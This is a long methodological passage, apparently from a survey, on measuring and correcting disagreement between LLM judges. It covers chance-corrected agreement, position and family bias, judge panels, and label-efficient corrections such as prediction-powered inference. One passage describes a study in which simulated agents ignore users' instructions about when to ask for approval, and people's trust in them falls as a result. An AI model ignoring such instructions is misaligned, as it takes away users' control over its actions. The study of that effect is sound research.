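Raw percentages are a poor way to place criteria on this scale. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, but only 69.3% of verdicts about the type of justification a model gave. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.45 on correctness (Cohen's kappa) and 0.51 on justification type (Krippendorff's alpha). The small difference between these values means little because they are different statistics. Because raw rates include chance agreement, an agreement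 rate on relevance in the chart study by Laskar and colleagues can't be compared directly with one on factual correctness.

### What an overall score hides

Evaluators often combine several criteria into one score, which can make opposite disagreements disappear. Suppose two oracles rate the same answer:

| | Factual support | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First oracle | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
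| Second oracle | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The two oracles give the answer the same average score, even though their scores differ by three points on each criterion. A developer who followed the first oracle would shorten the answer, while one who followed the second would correct its facts. There is a right answer about the facts, but there may not be one about length.

An overall score can also hide disagreement on a criterion that carries little weight. *RobustMAD* instructs its judges to penalise low technical accuracy heavily, so their overall scores had a kappa of 0.88 despite the 0.17 for style and clarity. This weighting is sensible for inspecting industrial products, where a missed defect matters more than a clumsy sentence. But the 0.88 is almost no evidence about whether the two models would be interchangeable as judges of writing.

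In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), seven language models rated simplified texts and agreed more on one overall rating than on separate ratings for meaning and simplicity. The paper concludes that a single rating is simpler and more reliable, but the models' agreement could come from a shared general impression as easily as from a better assessment of each text. The overall rating also doesn't show whether a text lost part of its meaning or remained too hard to read.

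One judge's scores on two criteria can carry quite different information. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the open-weight Gemma 3 rated summaries for consistency and fluency, and alpha between the two sets of scores was −0.42, which means a summary's two scores were further apart than chance would predict. Averaging them would hide whether a middling average belonged to a fluent summary with factual errors or an accurate one that read badly.

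## How should disagreement between oracles be read when other models are scored?

The share of items on which two oracles disagree limits how accurate the oracles can be and how well any candidate can score against them, whatever caused the disagreement. Finding the cause takes further checks.

### What two oracles reveal about each other

Take items with two possible verdicts, one of them right. Suppose the oracles differ on a share *d* of the items and are both wrong on a share *w*. On every split item exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to *d* + 2*w*, and

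average error = d/2 + w

If two oracles differ on 20% of items and are both wrong on another 6%, their average error is 16%, but comparing their verdicts shows only the 20% disagreement.

A candidate matches both oracles or neither on a consensus item, and exactly one of them on a split item. Let *m* be the share of all items that are consensus items the candidate matches, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares on which it sides with the first and second oracle. Its two agreement scores are

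A₁ = m + s₁ and A₂ = m + s₂, where s₁ + s₂ = d

When two oracles disagree on an item, a candidate model can match at most one of them. If they disagree on a share *d* of items, the candidate's average agreement with the two cannot exceed 1 − *d*/2, and its two agreement scores cannot differ by more than *d*. For example, if the oracles disagree on 20% of items, even a perfect judge averages no more than 90% across the two, and no candidate's scores can be more than 20 points apart.

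The same rule applies to the correct labels as to a candidate, so the two oracles' accuracies can differ by at most *d*, the share of items on which they disagree. Two oracles that agree on 97% of items are within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, though both may be inaccurate.

Both limits still hold if judges can also call a tie, although a candidate may then match neither oracle on a split item. The limits give a rough idea of how often the two oracles disagreed in the chart study by Laskar and colleagues. On trend captions, LLaVA-Next scored 66.7% against GPT-4o and 83.4% against LLaVA-Critic-70B, so the oracles must have differed on at least 16.7% of verdicts. LLaVA-Critic-7B's two scores were 16.1 points apart and averaged about 77%, so the oracles cannot have differed on more than about 46% of verdicts.

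The gaps don't show which oracle was better. Both of these candidates are related to LLaVA-Critic-70B, but XGen-MM, which isn't, also scored higher against it than against GPT-4o, by 13.5 points. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 6.9 points higher against GPT-4o. Since the prompts allowed ties, part of the difference could come from one oracle calling more ties than the other.

### One candidate, two scores

Suppose two oracles judge 1,000 items and agree on 800. The table shows how two candidates compare with them.

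| | Items | X matches first oracle | X matches second oracle | Y matches first oracle | Y matches second oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus items | 800 | 720 | 720 | 700 | 700 |
| Split items | 200 | 140 | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| All items | 1,000 | 860 | 780 | 880 | 720 |

Candidate X scores 86% against the first oracle and 78% against the second. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the items on which the oracles disagree, where X matched the first oracle more often. Candidate Y matched fewer of the items on which the oracles agree, but it matched the first oracle even more often where they disagree. Y therefore scores two points higher than X against the first oracle and six points lower against the second.

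Averaging the two scores gives X 82% and Y 80%. When only two verdicts are possible, every candidate gets half a point for each item on which the oracles differ. The average therefore ranks candidates only by the items on which the oracles agree and ignores the candidates' verdicts on the other 200.

Reporting consensus and split items separately is more informative. X matched 90% of the consensus items and sided with the first oracle on 70% of the split ones. The 70% describes whose judgment X resembles, not X's quality. Suppose an independent check finds that the first oracle was right on 110 of the 200 split items. X sided with it on 140, and depending on which 140, X could be right on anywhere from 50 to 170 of the 200.

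### Finding out why the oracles split

Several cheap checks can explain many disagreements between oracles before anyone pays for labels. A sensible order is to repeat the call, swap the positions of the answers, look for a constant offset between the oracles' scores, check whether an oracle favors models from its own family, clarify the criterion, and then adjudicate the disagreements that remain.

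Repeating the call shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose one oracle passes an item with probability *p*₁ and the other with probability *p*₂. They contradict each other with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁), and each contradicts itself on a rerun with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Then

(disagreement between the oracles) − (average disagreement of each with itself) = (p₁ − p₂)²

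averaged over the items. If the oracles contradict each other on 20% of items and themselves on 8% and 6%, then 7 points are noise and 13 reflect a stable difference. If almost nothing is left after the subtraction, a majority over several calls is a better remedy than adjudication.

The repeats have to be new verdicts on the same output. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM 5.2 do 220 professional tasks twice, and their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave matching verdicts on 77.7% of the tasks. That figure mixes noise in the judge with real differences between the two outputs, so it can't serve as the baseline here.

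In pairwise judging, the next check is to swap the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changes 14.7% of its verdicts when the order is reversed. A second oracle unaffected by order would disagree with MiniMax in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so position alone would produce a disagreement rate of about 7%, averaged over both orders. A disagreement that disappears when the answers are swapped is weak evidence about their quality. An oracle that reverses itself effectively has no verdict on that pair, and the evaluator can record a tie. If both oracles keep their verdicts in both orders, position isn't the cause of their disagreement.

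An offset between two oracles' scores means that one is more generous than the other. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that do useful work before the user asks for it. Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same 2,070 simulated runs. Qwen's scores averaged 0.427 and Gemini's 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether the work was correct and based on what the agent had seen. The mean difference and the mean absolute difference were both 0.170, which can only happen if Gemini's score was practically never below Qwen's.

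With yes-or-no verdicts, an offset between judges shows up as disagreements that nearly all go the same way. The same two judges assessed whether an agent had given an urgent task immediate attention. They disagreed on 26.7% of runs, and the published rates imply that Gemini alone returned a yes on about 26.4% and Qwen alone on only 0.3%. This pattern suggests that the judges applied different thresholds. The evaluator has to set the threshold, and adjudicating hundreds of individual runs would be a slow way to discover the difference.

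An offset doesn't always justify adding a constant to one oracle's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of replacing one judge with another, recommends this only if the general level of the scores has moved. It recommends rescoring items if their ranking has changed, and withholding the scores if the new judge can no longer distinguish good items from bad.

Family preference produces an offset for some makers' models and not for others, so it is an unlikely explanation for an offset that is about the same for all of them. In the voice-agent study, when the judges couldn't see the correct call, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate was 8.1 points higher than GPT-5's for the Gemini model's responses, but only 0.4 points higher for Qwen's and 0.5 points higher for the GPT model's. General leniency would have raised all three rates. To tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the Gemini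 model too generously or GPT-5 scored it too harshly, the evaluator would need a judge from a third maker or, better, independent labels.

The remaining disagreements may come from the wording of the criterion. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), the main judge and GPT-5.5 put only 50.9% of 3,000 conversation turns in the same category. The paper attributes the differences to where each judge drew the line between categories rather than to noise. The evaluator should then define that line in the instruction and run both oracles again. If the disagreements disappear, the oracles had been applying different standards, though their new agreement doesn't make the instruction right.

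Adjudication comes last because it is expensive. It means checking the remaining splits against a program, a source document or people who don't know which oracle said what. If the first oracle turns out to be right on a share *r* of all the split items, the two accuracies differ by

a₁ − a₂ = d(2r − 1)

Consensus items add the same amount to both accuracies, so the split items alone show which oracle is more accurate. In the 1,000-item example, being right on 110 of the 200 splits puts the first oracle two points ahead. A near-even result, such as the 52% to 48% in the voice-agent study, means the two are about equally accurate. How accurate they are depends on *w*, which can be measured only with labels on consensus items.

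### Agreement about items and agreement about models

Two oracles can disagree about many responses and still give a model nearly the same score. If the first oracle passes 100 responses that the second fails, and the second passes 100 others that the first fails, the model's pass rate is the same under both. The pass rates differ only when one oracle passes more of the disputed responses than the other.

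Oh and colleagues report agreement at both levels. One of their measures asks whether an agent dealt with the urgent task immediately and explicitly put off a competing one. Qwen and Gemini gave identical decisions on 89.7% of runs, but kappa was only 0.438. Both judges usually said no, with Qwen giving credit on 12.5% of runs and Gemini on 7.9%. These figures imply that both gave credit on about 5% of runs, Qwen alone on 7.4% and Gemini alone on 2.9%. Of the runs that at least one judge credited, both credited only about a third.

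Each run used one configuration, meaning a model and the software that operates it, and the 23 main configurations had 90 runs each. The two judges' average scores per configuration correlated at 0.950 on this measure, 0.980 on trust and 0.993 on the quality of the work. The choice between these judges hardly matters for deciding whether Claude Opus 5 plans its time better than a small Qwen model, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether one particular run succeeded.

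Part of the 0.993 correlation is guaranteed, because the quality score includes checks by a program that are the same whichever model is the judge. The configurations' scores also ranged from about 14 to 67 out of 100. A correlation over such a wide range is little evidence that the judges would rank close pairs the same way, such as GPT 5.6 Sol at 57.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 56.7 in the same software.

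Zeinali and colleagues measured agreement between judges only on individual items. They estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. A judge model compares the system's work with an expert's, and the system is credited with the dollar value of the expert's time if it wins or ties. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini judged the same GLM 5.2 outputs, each pair gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time.

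Counting wins and ties as one outcome raised agreement between judges only to 72.8–79.2%, so most of their disagreements were about whether the work deserved any credit. If each comparison has a right answer, the two judges in any pair have an average error rate of at least 10%. Experts agreed with Gemini on 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

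This much disagreement weakens some of the paper's conclusions more than others. Gemma 4 31B produced about 2.5 times as much net value per unit of energy as GLM 5.2, mostly because it used 77% less energy, a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge. GLM 5.2's lead in value per task is more fragile. Its outputs were worth $74 on average, and the published ratios imply about $68 for second-place Qwen3.6-27B. That ranking depends on one judge's verdicts, and the three-judge comparison didn't include Qwen's outputs.

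### What averaging cancels and what it keeps

The score that a judge gives an output can be thought of as a sum:

score = quality + the judge's general leniency + the judge's bias toward that model + noise

Averaging over many items shrinks only the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a single run falls to about 0.03 in an average of 90 runs. A bias of 0.05 toward one model stays at 0.05 however many runs there are. Leniency toward all models also remains, but it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's average from another's.

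Random errors in pass/fail verdicts also shrink the differences between models, and averaging can't undo that. If a judge reverses the correct verdict on a random 20% of items, true pass rates of 80% and 60% become 68% and 56%.

Averaging the scores of two judges halves a bias that only one of them has, but does not reduce a bias they share. Because the judges agree, a shared bias may be mistaken for a finding. The trust scores reported by Oh and colleagues may be an example of this. Both judges rated how much a user would trust each agent, and their ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent acted as independently as the user wanted (0.23). Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.25 out of 5 for trust, although it chose the expected degree of independence on only 52.4% of tasks.

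The researchers also showed simulated week-long histories to 30 people. The agent's work was always correct, but in some histories it ignored the user's instructions about when to ask for approval. When an agent that had followed those instructions stopped doing so, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. The participants and the judges rated different runs, so this doesn't directly measure the judges' error, but it suggests that both judges give less weight than people do to whether an agent follows such instructions. This shared tendency can't be detected from the 0.980 correlation between the judges' average trust scores.

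### A finding should keep its sign under every judge

Fixing a rule in advance keeps an evaluator who has scores from several judges from reporting only the judge that gives the clearest result. For example, the evaluator could decide to claim that model A is better than model B only if A scores higher under every judge. Under that rule, the voice-agent study couldn't have named a best model from the verdicts without correct calls, because its two judges ranked different models first.

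Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, used a version of this rule in a study of how to repair harmful training data. GPT-4o had been the usual judge in this field, and Epifano wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Epifano set two conditions in advance. The two judges' scores had to correlate at 0.9 or more, and every comparison in the first batch had to keep its sign in all training runs. Luna met both conditions, with a correlation of 0.95.

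Gemini 3.8 Flash then served as a third judge. Ten of the paper's 11 main comparisons have results from all three judges, and eight of those led to the same conclusion whichever judge was used. In each of the other two, one judge's scores showed a small but clear effect and the others' did not. These effects were 1.7 and 0.1 percentage points by Luna's scores, so the choice of judge changed the conclusion only where the effect was small. The conclusions were this consistent even though Gemini agreed with GPT-4o noticeably less on single answers (a kappa of 0.76) than Luna did (0.90).

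A matching sign is weak evidence by itself. If two models are equally good and the judges' errors are unrelated, two judges will favour the same model half the time, and three will do so a quarter of the time. They agree more often in practice, because they score the same outputs and an unusually good batch raises all their scores. Epifano therefore trained each version of the model three times and counted an effect as clear only if it had the same sign in all three and was statistically significant.

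The rule also depends on choosing judges that could plausibly disagree. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* chose Claude Opus 4.8 as its second judge because it is severe, and recorded in advance how it would interpret the results. A severe judge tests whether a finding depends on a lenient one, but severity applied equally to two models mostly cancels out when they are compared, so a judge with a different preference among model families would be a harder test.

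An effect can keep the same sign across analyses while its size changes. In the family-preference study by Awuni and colleagues, the overall preference score was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis, but it fell from 0.067 to 0.037 when the researchers left out the Qwen judge. We can safely conclude from these numbers that judges favour their own family, but the 0.067 figure depends on which judges were on the panel.

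Readers also need to know when a plan changes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) registered its judges, hypotheses and analysis before the main test. It predicted low agreement on items, with a median kappa below 0.6, but similar rankings of systems, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. After the results from its three Anthropic judges were in, it dropped an open-weight judge for practical reasons and changed how a majority vote treats ties. The paper discloses both, so readers can assess whether the results could have influenced the changes.

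### When people disagree about the same items

Oracles disagree on some items because any raters would. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* groups items by how well human raters agreed and compares a judge with people in each group. It covers the code summaries with three raters each, 400 descriptions of code changes with six each, and 124 code samples with nine each.

For some summaries, the three human raters all gave different scores for how well the text covers the code. On these summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the middle human score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a single rater's agreement with the other two was about zero. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seemed to be better than people at finding the human consensus on disputed summaries, with an alpha 0.43 higher in both languages.

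The researchers then put a person in the judge's place. They set one rater aside, picked out the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared the first rater with them. This human "judge" led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting items because certain raters disagree guarantees that those raters will look bad on them, and any rater not used in the selection will look good by comparison.

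When two oracles give opposite verdicts on an item, any candidate that gives two-way verdicts must match exactly one of them. Over all such items, the candidate's agreement with the two oracles therefore averages 50%, even if it tosses a coin, while the oracles' agreement with each other is zero by definition. This gap is not evidence that the candidate handles difficult items better than the oracles do.

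An unfair baseline can also produce an apparent lead. On disputed ratings of how well a message explains the reason for a code change, GPT-4's agreement with the median human score (alpha) was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters themselves. But a median is less noisy than one person's score. When the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

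Judges also fell short on items where people agreed. On the code summaries that all three raters scored identically for coverage, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68. The human alpha of 1.00 on these items again results from how they were selected, this time in people's favour. For the code-change messages, the researchers corrected for this by using five raters to choose the items and testing the sixth. Human agreement fell to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it, and GPT-4 was still significantly lower.

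If both people and oracles disagree on an item, there may be no single right answer for adjudicators to find, and reporting the range of opinion is more honest. If people agree but the oracles disagree, at least one oracle has probably missed something. The paper recommends reporting each group separately and keeping disputed items for human review.

### What discarding split items costs

Keeping only the items on which the oracles agree gives cleaner labels, but the remaining errors are ones both oracles made. In the 1,000-item example, if both oracles are wrong on 60 of the 800 items they agree on, 7.5% of the consensus labels are wrong, compared with an average of 16% for the two oracles over the whole set. A candidate that resembles the oracles is likely to repeat their shared errors and have them marked correct.

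As with AlignEval's filter, the test also loses many of the close calls that separate two good candidates. When the oracles score models' outputs, the lost items differ from model to model. One model might be scored on 90% of its responses and another on 75%, with the difficult ones missing from both.

Strict filters can leave very few cases. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, all six raters agreed on how well a message described a code change for only 8.5% of the messages, and using those alone made the margins of error 1.3 to 2 times wider. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a document is out of date. Removing the cases with answers known to be flawed left the direction of every main result unchanged. A stricter filter left six cases, and one model's result changed sign, to a difference of 17 points, which is equivalent to one case out of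 six.

Giving disputed items less weight is a gentler option. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* weights each item by how much closer the human ratings are to one another than to scores drawn at random. In its five-point example, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0. When messages were rated on how well they explained the reason for a code change, the most disputed half kept 17% of the total weight. This method needs several human ratings per item. With only two oracles and two-way verdicts, every split looks the same, so the verdicts alone cannot distinguish close calls from plain mistakes.

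## Can several oracles or a statistical correction replace independent labels?

When two oracles give opposite verdicts, a third can break the tie without human labels, but this does not correct items that the first two both got wrong. Finding out how common those shared errors are requires some ground-truth labels. Methods that combine an oracle with a small labelled sample can reduce the number of labels needed, though seldom by more than half.

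### Do juries of smaller models judge better than one large model?

Verga and colleagues (2024) made the original case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They pooled the verdicts of several smaller models from different families instead of relying on one large model. According to Kohli's summary of their results, these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

In Kohli's nine-judge study, the panel had no real advantage over its best member. He sees no contradiction with Verga and colleagues' results, because they compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one. On his main dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, while its members averaged 67.5%. A panel therefore protects an evaluator from picking a poor judge, which is useful because nobody can tell which judge is best without labels.

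A panel costs more to run than any one of its members. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) reduced the cost by calling a third judge only when the first two disagreed. The first two, the open-weight models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, marked answers to factual questions as true or false, with a reference answer in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo broke the ties. When Llama answered questions from the NQ-Open set, the three judges' separate kappas with a human majority were 0.74, 0.83 and 0.79, and the combination reached 0.93. The combination had the highest kappa of any method in all 16 pairings of an answering model with a question set.

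With two-way verdicts, this procedure gives the same result as a vote among all three judges, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. It also costs less. If the first two judges disagree on 15% of answers, the evaluator pays for an average of 2.15 verdicts per answer instead of three. The tiebreaker, GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't need to be the strongest judge. On its own, it matched people less well than Llama did in 13 of the 16 pairings.

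The vote helped much more here than in Kohli's study. If true and false answers were about equally common, three judges with those kappas and unrelated errors would together reach about 0.94, close to the 0.93 that Badshah and Sajjad measured. This may be because the judges had reference answers. A judge that only has to compare an answer with a reference makes occasional slips, which are less likely to coincide than errors caused by gaps in knowledge. Without references, the judges would probably share more mistakes, and the tiebreaker isn't used when the first two judges agree on a wrong answer. If both are wrong on 6% of items, the final accuracy can't exceed 94%, even with a perfect tiebreaker.

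### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Three judges can, under strong assumptions, reveal how accurate each of them is without any labels. Suppose that verdicts are two-way, that each judge is equally accurate on items that should pass and items that should fail, and that the judges' errors are unrelated. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are two judges' accuracies and *A*₁₂ is their agreement, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

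Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions. A third judge adds one unknown and two equations, so the evaluator can solve for each accuracy:

(2q₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the evaluator must also assume that the judges do better than chance.

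The Dawid–Skene method (1979) extends this idea to any number of judges and labels. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then recalculates the probable labels, giving more weight to judges that appear more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated. Suppose three equally accurate judges agree pairwise on 80% of items. If their errors are unrelated, each is about 88.7% accurate. But they would agree just as often if all three were wrong on the same 10% of items and made unrelated errors on the rest, and each would then be about 78.5% accurate.

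| | Unrelated errors | All wrong on the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of each pair | 80% | 80% |
| Items on which all three agree | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.2% | 14.6% |

Agreement alone can't distinguish these two cases, because in both, all three judges agree on 70% of items and each judge is the odd one out on 10%.

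People could settle the question by checking just 50 of the unanimous verdicts. They would probably find no mistakes in the first case and about seven in the second.

Shared errors also distort the Dawid–Skene weights, because judges that repeat one another's mistakes agree often and so appear reliable. This may be why the method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on Kohli's main dataset. He cites a newer method, CARE, that models the connections between judges and reduces the error of the combined verdict by up to 25%.

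Checks without labels are more useful for eliminating judges than for validating them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight judges with two proprietary ones on feedback that small models had written for dental hygiene students. For two of the open judges, the researchers found no detectable difference on six of seven measures between how well the open judge agreed with the proprietary judges and how well the proprietary judges agreed with each other. They note that this does not prove the judges are equivalent.

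DeShong and colleagues found practical problems in their checks, including cut-off responses and warnings of false content that one proprietary judge gave and no other judge supported. But they state that only independent expert grading can show whether the judges are accurate, and they have not yet done this grading.

### Correcting a judge's score with a small labelled sample

With some labels, an evaluator can measure a judge's two error rates and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's observed acceptance rate combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it lets through:

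observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's answers and has a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.714, so about 714 of 1,000 answers are correct. The judge accepts 643 of those and 57 of the 286 wrong ones, which adds up to the 700 it accepted.

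This judge's raw score is too low for any model that is right more than two-thirds of the time and too high for any model below that.

The correction matters most when what is being counted is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If only 2% of pairs were really similar, a judge with these error rates would label almost 5% as similar, because its false positives would outnumber its true matches.

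The two error rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares using human labels to correct a judge with using the same labels alone to estimate the model's score. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to give the more precise result, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena data, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judges' task was easier.

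### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the labelled answers. It applies the judge to a large unlabelled set, then corrects the result by the judge's average error on a labelled sample:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 other answers from the same model, chosen at random, people accept 72% and the judge accepts 70.5%. The judge was 1.5 points too strict on the labelled answers, so we add 1.5 points to the 70% and get a corrected estimate of 71.5%.

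A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less closely related to the human labels. If the judge is useless, PPI++ uses only the human labels.

The table compares the methods using the earlier example, in which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and the model is right 71.4% of the time. It assumes labels for 200 randomly chosen items and an unlimited number of judge verdicts. The last column shows how many labels would give the same precision without a judge.

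| Method | Margin of error (95%) | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points | 200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±6.6 points | 182 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 points | 318 |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points | 382 |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the model's accuracy directly. But it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the full set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ, so its labelled answers should be a random sample of the answers under test.

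*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces constrained maximum likelihood, a method for very small labelled samples. It jointly estimates how often the model fails, how often the judge flags a failure and how often the judge flags a good answer by mistake. The estimates are the values that make the observed human labels and judge verdicts most probable.

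With few labels, such a search can settle on implausible error rates for the judge, so the method restricts each rate to a range, by default the 75% credible interval from the labelled sample. If the judge flagged 18 of 20 known failures, for example, the search covers only detection rates between about 78% and 94%. The true rate may lie outside that range, so the restriction reduces noise but can introduce some bias.

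Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A second version, which estimates the rates separately for answers grouped by the judge's confidence, had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's. Since this kind of error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the best-case gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. These gains are useful when experts are expensive, but experts are still needed.

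### Why one model's error rates may not fit another's

An evaluator who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's outputs can reuse them for another model only if both models' answers are equally easy for the judge to assess. A judge may miss more of a model's mistakes if they are fluently written, or if the judge would have made them too.

Suppose two models are both right 71.4% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from either model, but it rejects 80% of the first model's wrong answers and only 70% of the second's. The raw scores are therefore 70.0% and 72.9%. If the evaluator corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on the first model, they become 71.4% and 75.5%. The correction widens the gap from 2.9 points to 4.1, even though the models are equally accurate.

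The gap grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The closer J is to zero, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where the models' true scores are known. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

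| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was better in biology, but the raw verdicts put Qwen well ahead, and the correction with shared error rates more than doubled that mistake. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also had a much lower J on the Gemma model's answers, so judges favoring their own model family can't fully explain the difference.

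Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. But a shared correction can mislead even when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the data were compatible with equal values of J for the two models, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically tied. Measuring J separately also requires labels for every model, which brings back much of the work that reusing a correction was meant to avoid.

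### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. This holds however many judge verdicts the evaluator collects. An evaluator who would need 400 labels without a judge still needs at least 200 with one.

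A small example shows why. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes in marking them. The most helpful judge with that many mistakes catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones. Only half of its rejections are then justified, so a rejection tells the evaluator no more than a coin toss would. The general formula is

gain in effective labels ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

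where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so each label is worth at most 1.8. When the judge is no better than the model, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, which gives the factor of two.

The proof assumes that true scores and judge verdicts are binary, that the evaluator labels a uniform random sample, and that the correction is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Dorner and colleagues use this last condition to describe a new model that has overtaken its judge.

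A better judge can save more labels, and the limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Judging can also be easier than answering, and a judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts provides more information. A better sampling method than random selection may help a little. The proof doesn't cover constrained maximum likelihood because that method accepts some bias.

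The gain was usually less than a factor of two, even when the judge was stronger than the model it judged. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

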